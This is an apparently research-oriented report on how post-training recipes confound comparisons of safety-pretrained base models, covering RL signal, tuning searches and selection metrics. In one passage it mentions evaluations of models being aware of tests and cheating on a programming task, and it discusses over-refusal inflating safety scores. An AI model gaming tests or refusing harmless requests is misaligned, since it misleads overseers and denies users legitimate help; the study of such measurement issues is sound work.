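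These results affect how to design the control model. Suppose a researcher adds safety documents in an extra midtraining stage with a falling learning rate and uses the model from before that stage as the control. The two models then differ in training data, token count and probably sharpness, so a fixed recipe might fit them differently for reasons unrelated to safety. Midtraining the control on the same number of tokens of ordinary text, with the same learning rate schedule, removes this problem, though it doesn't guarantee that the same settings will suit both models.

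### Unequal training signal in reinforcement learning

In RL, a recipe can suit one model better than another even if the learning rate suits both. Many recipes use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several replies to each prompt and the algorithm compares each reply's reward with the group's average. Training makes above-average replies more likely and below-average replies less likely. If every reply earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt's rewards. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) therefore treats a group of eight replies as informative only if between one and seven are correct.

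Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability p and a group has 16 attempts. The chance that the group contains both successes and failures is

1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶

The share of prompts that give useful signal is about 15% at a success rate of 1% and about 81% at 10%. If model A starts at 1% and model B at 10%, B gets useful signal from more than five times as many prompts as A under identical settings. This calculation assumes that all prompts are equally hard for a given model. If their difficulty varies while the average success rate stays the same, fewer prompts give useful signal.

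The formula gives the same value for p and 1 − p, which matters when RL rewards safety. Suppose the reward is for refusing harmful requests, and B already refuses 99% of the time while A refuses 90%. B then learns from only 15% of prompts, compared with 81% for A, so the same RL stage gives A much more safety training and may close the gap. A fixed recipe therefore tends to shrink the better model's lead when failures are rare, although it tends to widen that lead when successes are rare.

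Sampling more replies per prompt helps. With 64 replies, the share of informative prompts at a 1% success rate rises to about 47%. Another option is to discard uninformative prompts and draw new ones until the batch is full. Both models then train on the same number of informative prompts, but not on the same set.

Experiments confirm that base models can respond very differently to identical RL. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) trained two 3-billion-weight models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After 250 training steps with four attempts per prompt, Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. The experiment used a different RL algorithm, PPO, which doesn't rely on comparisons within a group, so the formula above cannot explain this gap. The paper examines reasoning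 habits, such as checking intermediate results, as a possible explanation.

Qwen and Llama differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot show which part of their training was responsible. *OctoThinker* (2025) gives better evidence because it changed the midtraining of one family. In its early experiments, Llama tended to give final answers too soon and repeat itself during RL. Midtraining on 200 billion tokens of a high-quality mixture, followed by a stage with worked reasoning, made Llama a suitable starting point for RL.

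In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) come closest to a controlled comparison. They pretrained a 1-billion-weight model from scratch on 50 billion tokens, and a second one with 10 billion extra tokens heavy in mathematics and reasoning. They applied RL directly to checkpoints of both. The second model gained substantially more from RL on MATH, a set of competition problems. It also gained more than a 4-billion-weight model with the original pretraining data, so data mattered more than size. Base models that solved more problems when allowed several attempts generally scored higher after RL.

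Bansal and colleagues found that for some early checkpoints, with 4 to 10 billion tokens of pretraining, RL improved the model on some seeds and failed on others. A researcher with one RL run per arm could mistake such a failure for an effect of pretraining. They also found that sampling more replies per prompt made no difference to the final result, but they trained every run until it stopped improving. This result is consistent with the signal calculation if a weak signal mainly slows learning, as it may. In that case, a recipe with a fixed number of steps would produce a worse final score.

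Extra training steps cannot help if the model never succeeds. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested small models on synthetic tasks that required them to combine several skills. Some models could perform every skill reliably but failed to improve because they never produced a complete solution during RL. A modest amount of supervised practice at combining the skills made large gains possible. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites work showing that models can also lose the ability to solve some hard prompts because small groups of sampled attempts, by chance, leave out the rare correct ones.

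A model that responds poorly to RL on one kind of task may respond well on another. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) applied RL with the same prompts, rewards and settings to Qwen3-4B-Base and to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained. Llama gained less than Qwen on automatically checked tasks. On a maths benchmark, its four RL versions scored between 42.6% and 47.8%, compared with 43.6% before RL. But when the reward came from a model that judges replies to ordinary chat prompts, Llama's score on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers, rose from 26.0% to 45.9%. So a safety-pretrained model that responds poorly to RL on maths may still respond well to RL on refusals.

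Qu describes a 2025 finding by Kang and colleagues that models with higher scores after SFT could end up weaker after identical RL. A researcher who tunes each model's SFT by the score it produces may therefore pick a worse starting point for RL.

### Overlap between intervention data and post-training data

Safety-oriented pretraining often adds text that resembles post-training data, such as refusals or conversations with a well-behaved assistant. Model B is then trained on this kind of material in both phases and model A only in post-training, so part of what post-training teaches will be new only to A.

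B may need fewer epochs than A, so training both for the number that suits A could distort the comparison by making B overfit, which adds to B's shortfall. Post-training may also supply A with what its pretraining lacked. The gap between the models then closes even when each has its best settings, and the smaller gap is a correct result for that post-training data. A recipe with few safety examples might leave a larger gap between the same two base models.

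No study in this area isolates overlap for safety data, but experiments on reasoning show that overlap can either increase or reduce the gain from RL. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) varied how often models saw hard problems in pretraining before they all went through RL. When pretraining already covered many problems of medium difficulty, RL added little. When exposure to harder problems was limited (20% in one setting), RL raised the share of very hard problems that the model solved in at least one of 128 attempts by more than 22 percentage points. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, extra mathematical text increased the gain from RL, which would be consistent with the model having started with too little of it.

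In *On the Interplay*, the models with the most exposure improved least during RL but still had the best final scores. Researchers should compare final outcomes as well as how much each model changed during post-training, because a safety-pretrained model that barely changes may have had less left to learn.

The similarity between fine-tuning data and pretraining text also matters. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, the two kinds of base model differed least after fine-tuning on Tülu 3, a general instruction dataset, and most after fine-tuning on code and music data. This is probably because Tülu 3 resembles the web text used in pretraining. A recipe whose data is close to what both models were pretrained on may therefore reveal little difference between them.

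RL can also favour one part of the pretraining data over another. *Echo Chamber* (2025) pretrained models on different mixtures of mathematical datasets and then trained them all with the same RL settings. The models tended to settle on the answer format of one dataset in the mixture. With GRPO, performance often collapsed briefly before it recovered, so a fixed stopping point could fall during one model's collapse but after another's. If safety documents introduce a distinctive way of refusing, RL might similarly make it more or less common, depending on which replies earn the reward.

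### Artefact or lasting difference in trainability

A gap between two models under one recipe may be an artefact of the settings or a lasting difference in trainability, meaning how well a base model learns from post-training and how much it keeps. An artefact disappears when each model gets settings that suit it. In the invented example, B's 6-point disadvantage at x = 0 is an artefact, though it is still real for a developer who uses that learning rate.

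A difference in trainability that persists across the settings developers might reasonably use is itself an effect of pretraining, so researchers should report it and not treat it as a nuisance. For example, if safety-oriented pretraining produces a model that loses its refusals more easily whatever the learning rate, that is a drawback of the intervention, while a model that keeps them more reliably may be its main benefit.

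A difference between A and B under tuned recipes doesn't by itself show that they differ in trainability. If B was already safer than A before post-training and both models changed by the same amount, B would still be safer afterward. A reversal of the ranking, like the one Yano and colleagues found after tuning, is stronger evidence, provided the tests before and after are comparable. A lead at every level of fine-tuning loss is also stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on which setting the researcher calls best.

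Two models with similar best results may also differ in how wide a range of settings works well. PIXEL's narrow range of workable learning rates is a lasting property of the model, and comparing models only at their best rates would miss most of it. This fragility matters a great deal to a developer that releases a base model's weights, but hardly at all to one that tunes carefully.

Whether a difference counts as lasting also depends on what the researcher tried to change. Springer and colleagues found a decline that persisted after they tuned the learning rate, and *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* then reduced it by changing how fine-tuning began or which data it included. A gap that changes with the recipe could also be due to chance, and ruling that out takes repeated runs of both models under several recipes. Researchers who claim that one base model is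 harder to make safe should therefore state which settings they varied and over what range.

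## Running a comparison with one fixed recipe

A fixed-recipe comparison measures D(h₀), the difference between two base models under one stated set of settings. The researcher chooses the recipe, freezes it before seeing any safety results, runs it on every arm, checks how well it suited each one, and reports the difference with those checks. Freezing the recipe first protects the result because a researcher who already knows that B looks safer at one learning rate can usually find a reason to prefer that rate.

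### Choosing the recipe

In the two invented curves from earlier, A does best at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and B at 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. B is 2 percentage points safer when each model is trained at its own best rate. Under a fixed recipe, the measured difference depends on where the shared settings came from.

| Source of the settings | Learning rate | B minus A | Arm it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned on the control, A | 10⁻⁵ | +6 | A |
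| Tuned on the treated arm, B | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | −10 | B |
| Best average over both arms | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | −2 | The arm more sensitive to the settings |
| Tuned on a separate model | Varies | Varies | The arm more like that model |
| Borrowed from another project | Varies | Varies | Often A, since most recipes come from ordinary models |

If the settings were tuned on the control, a benefit for B is more convincing, but a failure to find one is harder to interpret. Results from settings tuned on B are a poor basis for claiming a benefit, but if B shows no advantage even then, the intervention probably does little.

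Borrowing a published recipe requires no tuning and leaves the researcher few choices to abuse. But somebody tuned that recipe on a model of another size, or one with a shorter pretraining run. Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining made small models more fragile, so a recipe from a lightly trained model could be too harsh for both models being compared, possibly to different degrees.

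If the recipe is tuned on a separate model, neither arm influences it. When the intervention is a midtraining stage, the checkpoint from which both arms start is an obvious candidate. However, that checkpoint has not yet gone through the final decay of the pretraining learning rate, which Rofin and colleagues link to greater forgetting, so it may tolerate a higher fine-tuning learning rate than either arm does.

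Choosing the settings with the best average over both arms sounds neutral, and in the table it gives exactly the tuned difference. That happens only because the two curves are equally steep. Suppose that A's attack success rate rises by ax² as the setting x moves away from A's best value, and B's rises by b(x − d)², where d is the distance between the two best values. The average is lowest at x = bd/(a + b), and at that point

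S(B) − S(A) = ab(a − b)d² / (a + b)²

The shortfalls cancel when a = b. If B is three times as sensitive as A (a = 2, b = 6, d = −2), the right-hand side is −3, and B looks 5 points safer than A instead of 2. The compromise favours the more sensitive arm because it is closer to that arm's best setting.

These figures assume that the researcher tunes the recipe by attack success. In a real study, that would mean looking at the safety results before freezing the recipe. Researchers should instead tune by another measure, such as helpfulness or loss on held-out fine-tuning data, and the biases in the table are then only rough estimates.

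Besides recording settings such as the learning rate, the researcher should decide in advance what counts as a failed run, whether to restart such a run, and which signs of poor fit would justify trying a second recipe. Pilot runs are fine for catching crashes and checking helpfulness, as long as nobody runs the safety tests on them.

### What to hold identical

"The same recipe" covers more than most method sections list, and several items can differ between arms without anyone noticing.

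- The training data and its order. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark for language models, explains that fixing the order of documents is not enough when training joins several documents into one sequence. The joined sequences match only if the arms share a shuffling seed, a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and a maximum sequence length. Fully identical training also needs the same number of sequences per update, which is awkward if the arms run on different hardware.
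- The chat template, meaning the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, and the rule for which tokens count towards the loss.
- The origin of the preference pairs in DPO. If the control wrote the replies, the pairs reflect its own style and may suit it better. Replies from a third model avoid this.
- The number of steps, the learning rate schedule and the stopping rule. "Stop when held-out loss stops improving" is the same rule for everyone but gives each arm a different number of steps, so it is a mild form of per-model tuning. A strictly fixed recipe takes the last checkpoint after a set number of steps.
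- In RL, the prompts, the reward, the number of replies per prompt and the limit on their length. The training data itself cannot match, because each model writes its own replies. Any KL penalty should have the same β in every arm.
- The test conditions: system prompt, sampling temperature, maximum reply length, replies per request, and the judge that decides whether a reply complies.

### When one arm needs something extra

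Treating every model the same way can put one at a disadvantage. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) found a clear example in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, where they measured how well 61 language models predict text. On short abstracts, Google's Gemma-2-9B had a prediction error of 0.71 bits per byte, better than the 0.79 of Pythia-410M, which has about a twentieth as many weights. On long Wikipedia articles, Gemma's error was 2.22 and Pythia's was 1.07. Gemma needs a special token at the start of every input, but the testing software split long articles into windows that lacked it. Zhang and colleagues excluded Gemma from that part of the analysis.

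A pretraining intervention can create the same need if it relies on a special token, such as the harmfulness tag that Maini and colleagues used. If post-training includes no tagged examples, the model may stop using the token, and the comparison would then evaluate the intervention without its main mechanism.

Researchers should adapt the post-training data in this way only when the intervention cannot take effect otherwise, and they should write the adaptation into the recipe before running the safety tests. They should give the control the same adaptation, with the same token and tagged examples, and also run both models without the adaptation, which makes four runs per seed.

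An invented example shows why the extra runs are worthwhile. Without the adaptation, A has an attack success rate of 20% and B 18%; with it, the rates are 15% and 8%. Comparing the adapted B with the plain A gives a difference of −12 points, but 5 of those points come from tagged examples that also help the control. With both models adapted, the difference is −7 points. The adaptation lowers B's rate by 10 points and A's by 5, so the pretraining appears to make the tag more useful. If A never learns the token from so few examples, that is a legitimate advantage for B.

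The added token also makes some examples longer. This changes how training joins documents into sequences, which is supposed to be identical in both arms. Giving both arms the adapted data solves this problem too.

### Signs of poor fit

Once the runs finish, the researcher can look for signs that the recipe suited one base model less well than the other, but each sign has at least two possible explanations.

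| Sign in one arm only | Reading as poor fit | Other reading |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out fine-tuning loss still falling at the end | Too few steps or too low a learning rate | The material is newer to this arm |
| Held-out loss rising before the end | Too many epochs | The arm learned much of the material in pretraining |
| A drop in general ability | Too high a learning rate | This base model forgets more at any useful rate |
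| Larger drift from its own base model | The settings act more strongly on it | It had more to learn |
| RL rewards almost all equal within each prompt's group of replies | Prompts too easy or too hard for it | The arm already behaves as the reward requires |

A drop in ability after post-training can come from the base model itself or from a recipe setting that suits it poorly. The usual way to tell which is to post-train both base models again with lower and higher values of the suspect setting. If the drop disappears when the learning rate is halved, the original rate was a poor fit for that model. If the drop shrinks only at rates too low to turn the base model into an assistant, the cause is the base model itself.

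Researchers can measure drift as the average KL divergence between each post-trained model and its own base model on the same held-out text. The same settings can produce different amounts of drift, even in models with the same number of weights. A model that already predicts the post-training data well has less to learn from it. Models can also differ in how much a given change to their weights alters their output, as Springer and colleagues found with small models.

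If the checks suggest poor fit, the result is still valid for the frozen recipe. The researcher should publish it and describe any second recipe as an addition decided on afterwards. Quietly rerunning with gentler settings would defeat the purpose of freezing the recipe. The report should include each arm's raw attack success rate and fit checks, the difference between the rates, and the source of the settings. Repeated runs are needed to tell differences between the arms from noise.

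### Train-before-test

Research on benchmarks provides the best-developed argument that identical fine-tuning makes comparisons more valid. *Training on the Test Task* (2024), by Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt, argues that one family of models may seem better than another because its training included more material resembling the test. To correct for this, the paper proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task-relevant data before testing it.

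Zhang and colleagues applied this remedy, which they call train-before-test, to 61 models from six families, with up to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model separately for each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models, and then measured how similarly the benchmarks ranked the models. They used Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Fine-tuning raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76, and τ rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on about 76% of model pairs before fine-tuning and 88% after.

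Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same data for five epochs, but they tried three learning rates for each combination of model and benchmark and kept the one that did best on validation data. They also chose the best checkpoint for each model and, for models that had already been post-trained, decided separately whether to use a chat template. In this report's terms, this is per-model tuning with a small budget rather than a strictly fixed recipe. The experiment supports giving all models the same preparation, but it doesn't test whether they should share a learning rate.

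The headline figure also depends heavily on model size. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion weights, and larger models tend to do better on everything once all have been trained for the test. Among models with 7 to 8 billion weights, τ rose only from 0.19 to 0.28. This smaller gain is more relevant to a safety study whose two arms use models of the same size, although the estimates are rough because each size group held few models. Agreement between benchmarks is also only indirect evidence that a ranking is right.

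In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) use the same settings for every model within each benchmark. They replace fine-tuning with two stages of RL. In the first, the model trains on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the format. In the second, it trains on the benchmark's own questions without their answers and is rewarded for replies that match the majority of its 32 attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, every model trained for 100 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and then for 300 steps at 5 × 10⁻⁷.

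The rank correlation between GSM8K and another maths benchmark, MathQA, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. Wang and Heckel also compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, with versions that other groups had fine-tuned for reasoning. The fine-tuned versions led by an average of 27 points in published scores. The lead almost vanished after all the models were trained with the same RL. Some of the 27-point gap may come from differences in how the groups ran their tests, but the pattern recurred with a Llama model, where a 49-point lead on competition maths shrank to 6. Models that had learned from a stronger model's worked solutions kept an advantage.

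In safety research, train-before-test could remove the effect under study. Researchers would train both arms to refuse harmful requests and then test their refusals. We would learn how safe each base model can become with direct preparation, but little about how much safe behaviour B had learned from pretraining alone. If the intervention works mainly by giving the model early practice at refusing, A would get the same practice in post-training and the gap would close, much as it did for the maths models. Whether this early practice is a confound or the intended benefit depends on what the study is meant to measure.

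Wang and Heckel fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion weights separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, using the same settings each time. Its accuracy on a maths test varied by more than 16 points with the dataset, so a recipe's data can matter as much as any of its settings. When they dropped the first RL stage, the recipe still improved a maths model on maths problems, but a general model working on clinical cases collapsed and diagnosed appendicitis in 99.93% of its replies. The two runs differed in model and task, but they show that a recipe that works in one setting can fail completely in another. Researchers should read a sample of each arm's replies before trusting its score.

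If fine-tuning did not improve a model, Zhang and colleagues reported its score from before fine-tuning. This is sensible when the aim is to estimate a model's potential. In a fixed-recipe safety study, it would hide the recipe's failure to improve a base model, which the developer needs to know about.

### Why base-model tests are no substitute

Post-training two arms takes far more compute than measuring their perplexity, so it would be useful if measurements of the base models predicted the outcome. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, tested this on 50 variants of a model with 1 billion weights. Each variant continued pretraining on 100 billion tokens with a different combination of training objective, data mixture, learning rate and filtering. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned all 50 on three kinds of task (commonsense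 reasoning, answering with retrieved documents and answering from memory) and checked which measurement best predicted the winners across all 1,225 possible pairs.

Choosing between models by ordinary perplexity gave the wrong answer more than 60% of the time, which is worse than guessing. One likely reason is that some variants were trained to fill in gaps in text. These variants predicted ordinary text less well but usually scored higher on commonsense questions after fine-tuning. The best single predictor, the base model's score on question answering with a few examples in the prompt, was right for 70% to 77% of pairs. A classifier that combined five measurements reached about 75%. For the 20% of pairs with the closest results, even these predictors did little better than chance.

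The finding seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who report that base models with lower perplexity generally did better after fine-tuning (τ = 0.78). Model size probably explains the difference again. Perplexity separates small models from large ones very well, but Zeng and colleagues held size constant. Safety researchers compare models of the same size whose results may be close, and the predictors fail in such comparisons.

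It is hard to judge how much of this reflects the fine-tuning settings, because the paper's description of fine-tuning gives no learning rate, number of epochs or rule for choosing a checkpoint. The paper does list the pretraining learning rate of every variant, from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³. If all 50 variants shared one fine-tuning learning rate, some of the surprising winners may have won because that rate happened to suit them.

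### Whether a shortened recipe is enough

A full recipe may include SFT, DPO and RL, but a researcher with several arms might want to stop after SFT. The Language Model Interpretability team at Google DeepMind has published an informal result that gives this some support. The team applied SFT, with Google's own data mixture, to pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the production versions, which had completed all the later stages.

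The tests covered unsafe replies to harmful prompts, refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful, choices in alignment dilemmas, awareness of being tested, and cheating on a programming task. Automatic raters also judged behaviour on 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The SFT-only and production models had "remarkably similar" results throughout. To its surprise, the team concludes that pretraining and SFT together account for most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties. It does not extend the claim to other model families and warns that future Gemini versions may differ. It thinks many of the problems the raters flagged on the user prompts were false alarms, which could make two models look more alike than they are.

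For a pretraining study, the main difficulty is that this experiment follows each base model through successive stages, while a comparison of two base models requires the later stages to change both by about the same amount. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, the later stages changed the two models by different amounts. The gap between the safety-trained and web-trained copies appeared only with DPO, so stopping after SFT would have shown almost no effect of the pretraining data.

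SFT alone is therefore a reasonable way to screen many candidate interventions, though it may miss one whose benefit appears only later in post-training. Claims about finished assistants still require running the full recipe on both the control and the interventions that passed the screening.

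## Tuning the recipe separately for each base model

When each base model gets its own tuned recipe, the settings may differ between models, but the comparison must use the same procedure to search for them. The design of that search can determine which base model looks safer.

### The search procedure

Before the first trial, the researcher writes down one set of rules for all arms:

1. which settings vary, and over what range (the search space);
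2. how many trials each arm gets, and whether failed runs count;
3. which measurement picks the winner;
4. what to do if two settings score about the same, for example take the lower learning rate;
5. what to do if the best value lies at the edge of the range;
6. how many times to retrain each arm's chosen settings with new random seeds. The main result comes only from these final runs.

Most of a small tuning budget should go on the learning rate. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B on maths problems with several versions of LoRA. With one version, PiSSA, the best of three batch sizes at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ reached 16.1% accuracy. Tuning the learning rate at any one of those batch sizes raised accuracy to about 20.6%. The best learning rate rose with the batch size, so a researcher who changes the batch size should also shift the range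 of learning rates.

In DPO, β matters as well. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) tuned the learning rate first, at β = 0.2, and then β at the best learning rate. With four values of each, tuning one at a time takes seven trials instead of sixteen, but it can miss a good combination if the best learning rate depends on β. Neither setting made much difference in that study, which trained a model to recognise paraphrases. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) searched a dense grid on models of several sizes from one family and found much more sensitivity. The best learning rate changed with model size, and settings did not transfer from one training dataset to another. These results suggest caution about borrowing a search range from another project, but they don't show that the two arms of a safety study need different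 settings, because the arms share both size and dataset.

If the best value found lies at the edge of the search range, a better one may lie outside it. *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (2018) repeated the search with a new range whenever this happened. When comparing base models, the researcher should add the new values in every arm, even if only one arm needs them, so that the tuning budgets stay equal. Starting with a huge range can make good settings harder to find by random sampling, because the range also includes many poor ones. This happened in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* with two optimisers that needed very wide ranges.

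The 2018 study counted only trials that did not diverge. In a safety study, this rule can hide fragility. If half of B's trials collapse and none of A's do, B gets twice as many attempts for the same nominal budget. Counting failures as trials and reporting the number of failures in each arm is safer.

Researchers also need a rule for changing the settings when a run fails. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) used β = 0.05 for all its DPO runs except one, where it raised β to 0.2 because a 70-billion-parameter model began to output counting sequences or repeat itself. The change was sensible for that paper's purpose, but in a comparison of base models it would give one model an extra, hand-picked trial.

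The tie-break rule matters because Joshi and colleagues found that settings with nearly equal scores on the selection metric can differ widely in how much they damage other abilities. Preferring the lower learning rate usually keeps the assistant closer to its base model, which suits a study of what remains from pretraining.

### How the search space can change a ranking

The clearest early evidence comes from comparisons of optimisers. One study tuned only the initial learning rate and found that Adam, a widely used optimiser, did worse than simpler methods on an image task. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi, Shallue and colleagues, 2019) reproduced that result with the original code, then also tuned momentum, which controls how much of the last update carries over into the next, and ε, a small constant in Adam's update rule. With this extra tuning, all four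 optimisers reached nearly the same error. On another image task, Adam did worse than the momentum method when only the learning rate was tuned, but better when everything was tuned.

Choi and colleagues gave each optimiser its own search space, because settings with the same name can need different values in different optimisers. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020) points out that they chose the spaces by hand, using published results, experience and pilot trials. The trial count doesn't include that work. A shared space is easier to defend when the two base models have the same architecture, since each setting does the same thing in both. It could still favour the control if the researcher centres it on values that suited ordinary models, so the best value for each arm should lie well inside the range.

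Their budgets were 10, 50 or 100 trials, depending on the task, although in many cases fewer than 20 would have given similar results. They tuned several settings at once, so a search over the learning rate alone probably needs fewer trials.

Lee and colleagues recently found the same problem in work on language models. They compared plain LoRA with nine published variants, some of which had been claimed to give large improvements. Of the 64 earlier studies they surveyed, 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate. The table shows their accuracies for plain LoRA and PiSSA on maths problems, using Gemma-3-1B and a batch size of 64, averaged over three runs.

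| Learning rate | Plain LoRA | PiSSA | PiSSA minus LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.12% | 13.67% | +4.55 |
| 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 19.83% | 15.53% | −4.30 |
| Best for each method | 20.46% | 20.68% | +0.22 |

PiSSA looks clearly better at the low learning rate and clearly worse at the high one. With each method at its best rate, the gap is smaller than the variation between runs. On Qwen3-0.6B, all ten methods scored within 0.84 points of each other, although some needed a learning rate about 18 times lower than plain LoRA did. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports a similar pattern. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the variant LoRA-GA scored 64.06 on school maths problems and plain LoRA scored 52.82, but across the whole range of rates, plain LoRA's best score was higher than that of most variants.

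These experiments compare ways of fine-tuning the same base model, and they measure accuracy, so they show only that a fixed learning rate can create gaps of this size. The PiSSA result is a closer parallel to pretraining, because PiSSA changes the point from which the added weights start training, and two base models are also different starting points. Lee and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss at that point in Qwen3-0.6B and found it about ten times higher for PiSSA than for plain LoRA, while the best learning rate for PiSSA was ten times lower. A researcher could therefore measure the curvature for each base model before the search, which takes little compute, to see whether the best learning rates may be far apart.

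### How the selection metric decides the result

Suppose each arm has four trials, each with a higher learning rate than the last. Helpfulness is the share of harmless requests that a model answers well. At the highest rate, both models refuse most requests of any kind. The numbers are invented.

| Learning rate | A: helpfulness | A: attack success | B: helpfulness | B: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
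| Low | 52% | 24% | 54% | 16% |
| Medium | 60% | 18% | 61% | 12% |
| High | 62% | 20% | 63% | 19% |
| Very high | 35% | 5% | 36% | 6% |

If the researcher tunes for the lowest attack success rate, the very high learning rate wins in both arms and B looks 1 point less safe, but both assistants are nearly useless. If the researcher tunes for the highest helpfulness, the high rate wins and B looks 1 point safer. If the researcher requires helpfulness of at least 58% and then takes the lowest attack success rate, the medium rate wins in both arms and B looks 6 points safer.

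Selecting on the reported safety score therefore rewards refusal. It also biases the score downwards, because the winning trial is partly the luckiest one.

Selecting on helpfulness avoids both problems, but the search then doesn't account for damage to safety. In the example, moving from the medium to the high learning rate adds 2 points of helpfulness in each arm, but raises A's attack success rate by 2 points and B's by 7. The search selects the high rate in both arms, and most of B's advantage disappears. This result applies to a developer who tunes for helpfulness alone, but not to one who also checks safety.

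Similarly, a setting could have the lowest overall loss on held-out fine-tuning data and still do badly on the safety examples, because these are usually a small part of that data. They make up between 5% and 7% of the 2.15 million SFT conversations that Tice and colleagues used.

There are three common remedies.

A helpfulness floor, like the 58% requirement, excludes models that are safe only because they refuse nearly everything. The helpfulness test should include harmless requests that sound dangerous, since ordinary chat prompts may not reveal excessive refusal. The floor's level is partly arbitrary, so the researcher has to set it in advance. With a floor of 61.5%, only the high learning rate would qualify in either arm, and B's lead would shrink to 1 point again. An absolute floor ensures that both assistants reach the same minimum usefulness. A floor relative to each arm's best score,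 such as "within 3 points", is better if the intervention reduces capability somewhat and the researcher wants to know how safe a model developers would get after accepting that loss.

The second remedy is to choose settings on one set of harmful prompts (the validation prompts) and report results on another (the test prompts). Choi and colleagues likewise selected settings on validation data and reported test results. With 200 prompts and a true attack success rate of 20%, the measured rate has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points from the choice of prompts alone, although trials that use the same prompts share part of that error. Using separate test prompts prevents the researcher from reporting a score that was lucky on the validation prompts. It doesn't correct for excessive refusal, which lowers attack success on any set of harmful prompts.

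Fresh prompts leave a second source of luck, which is the training run itself. One run may produce a safer model than the same settings usually do, and the search tends to pick such a run. The test prompts then correctly measure an unusually safe model. Estimating what the settings produce on average requires retraining with new seeds.

The third remedy is to plot every trial, with helpfulness on one axis and attack success on the other, and compare the arms at equal helpfulness. In the example, drawing a straight line between the medium and high learning rates in each arm puts B ahead by 7 points at 61% helpfulness and by about 4.5 points at 62%. B's lead was only 1 point in the search for the highest helpfulness because that compared A at 62% with B at 63%, and B's attack success rate rose by 7 points as its helpfulness went from 61% to 63%. The plot needs enough trials to cover the range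 of helpfulness, and if the curves cross, there is no single answer. Luck can also favor an arm with more trials, since it has more chances to produce an unusually good point.

A reasonable combination is to use the floor and the validation prompts to choose each arm's settings, report the difference on test prompts with new seeds, and publish the curves from the trials. This takes little extra work because the trials have already been run and only the additional tests remain.

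### Unequal budgets and the luck of the best trial

If every trial's score is partly random, the best of many trials looks better than the best of a few, even if all the settings are equally good. Let V be the score of a random trial, with higher scores better, and let F(v) be the probability that V is at most v. The best of n independent trials is at most v only if all n are, which has probability F(v)ⁿ. The expected best score is therefore

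E[best of n] = ∫ v dF(v)ⁿ

For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this becomes μ + σeₙ, with

eₙ = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. Attack success is better when lower, so the expected best rate is μ − σeₙ. The next table uses a standard deviation of 3 points.

| Trials | eₙ | Expected advantage of the best trial over the average |
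|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 points |
| 8 | 1.42 | 4.3 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 5.6 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 6.7 points |

If model A gets 5 tuning trials and model B gets 20, B looks 2.1 points safer by chance alone. Equal budgets cancel this effect if both models' scores are equally noisy. If B's scores vary by 3 points across trials and A's by only 1, B still shows a false gain of 2.8 points when each model gets eight trials.

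In a real search, some of the variation in trial scores comes from the settings. Suppose the settings' true effects and the chance variation are both normally distributed, with standard deviations of 4 and 3 points, so that trial scores have a standard deviation of 5 (√(4² + 3²)). The best of eight trials then scores about 7.1 points above the mean on average. Of that gain, 16/25, or 4.6 points, is real and remains when the researcher retrains with new seeds. The other 2.6 points disappear. An unequal tuning budget can therefore create a real difference between the final assistants as well as a false one, and retraining with new seeds removes only the false part.

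By 2019, natural language researchers had already traced some published improvements to heavier tuning. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed publishing the expected best validation score as a curve over the number of trials. The curve requires no extra training, because researchers can estimate it from the trials they have already run. With N trials sorted from worst to best, v₁ to v_N, the estimate is

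Σ vᵢ × [ (i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ ]

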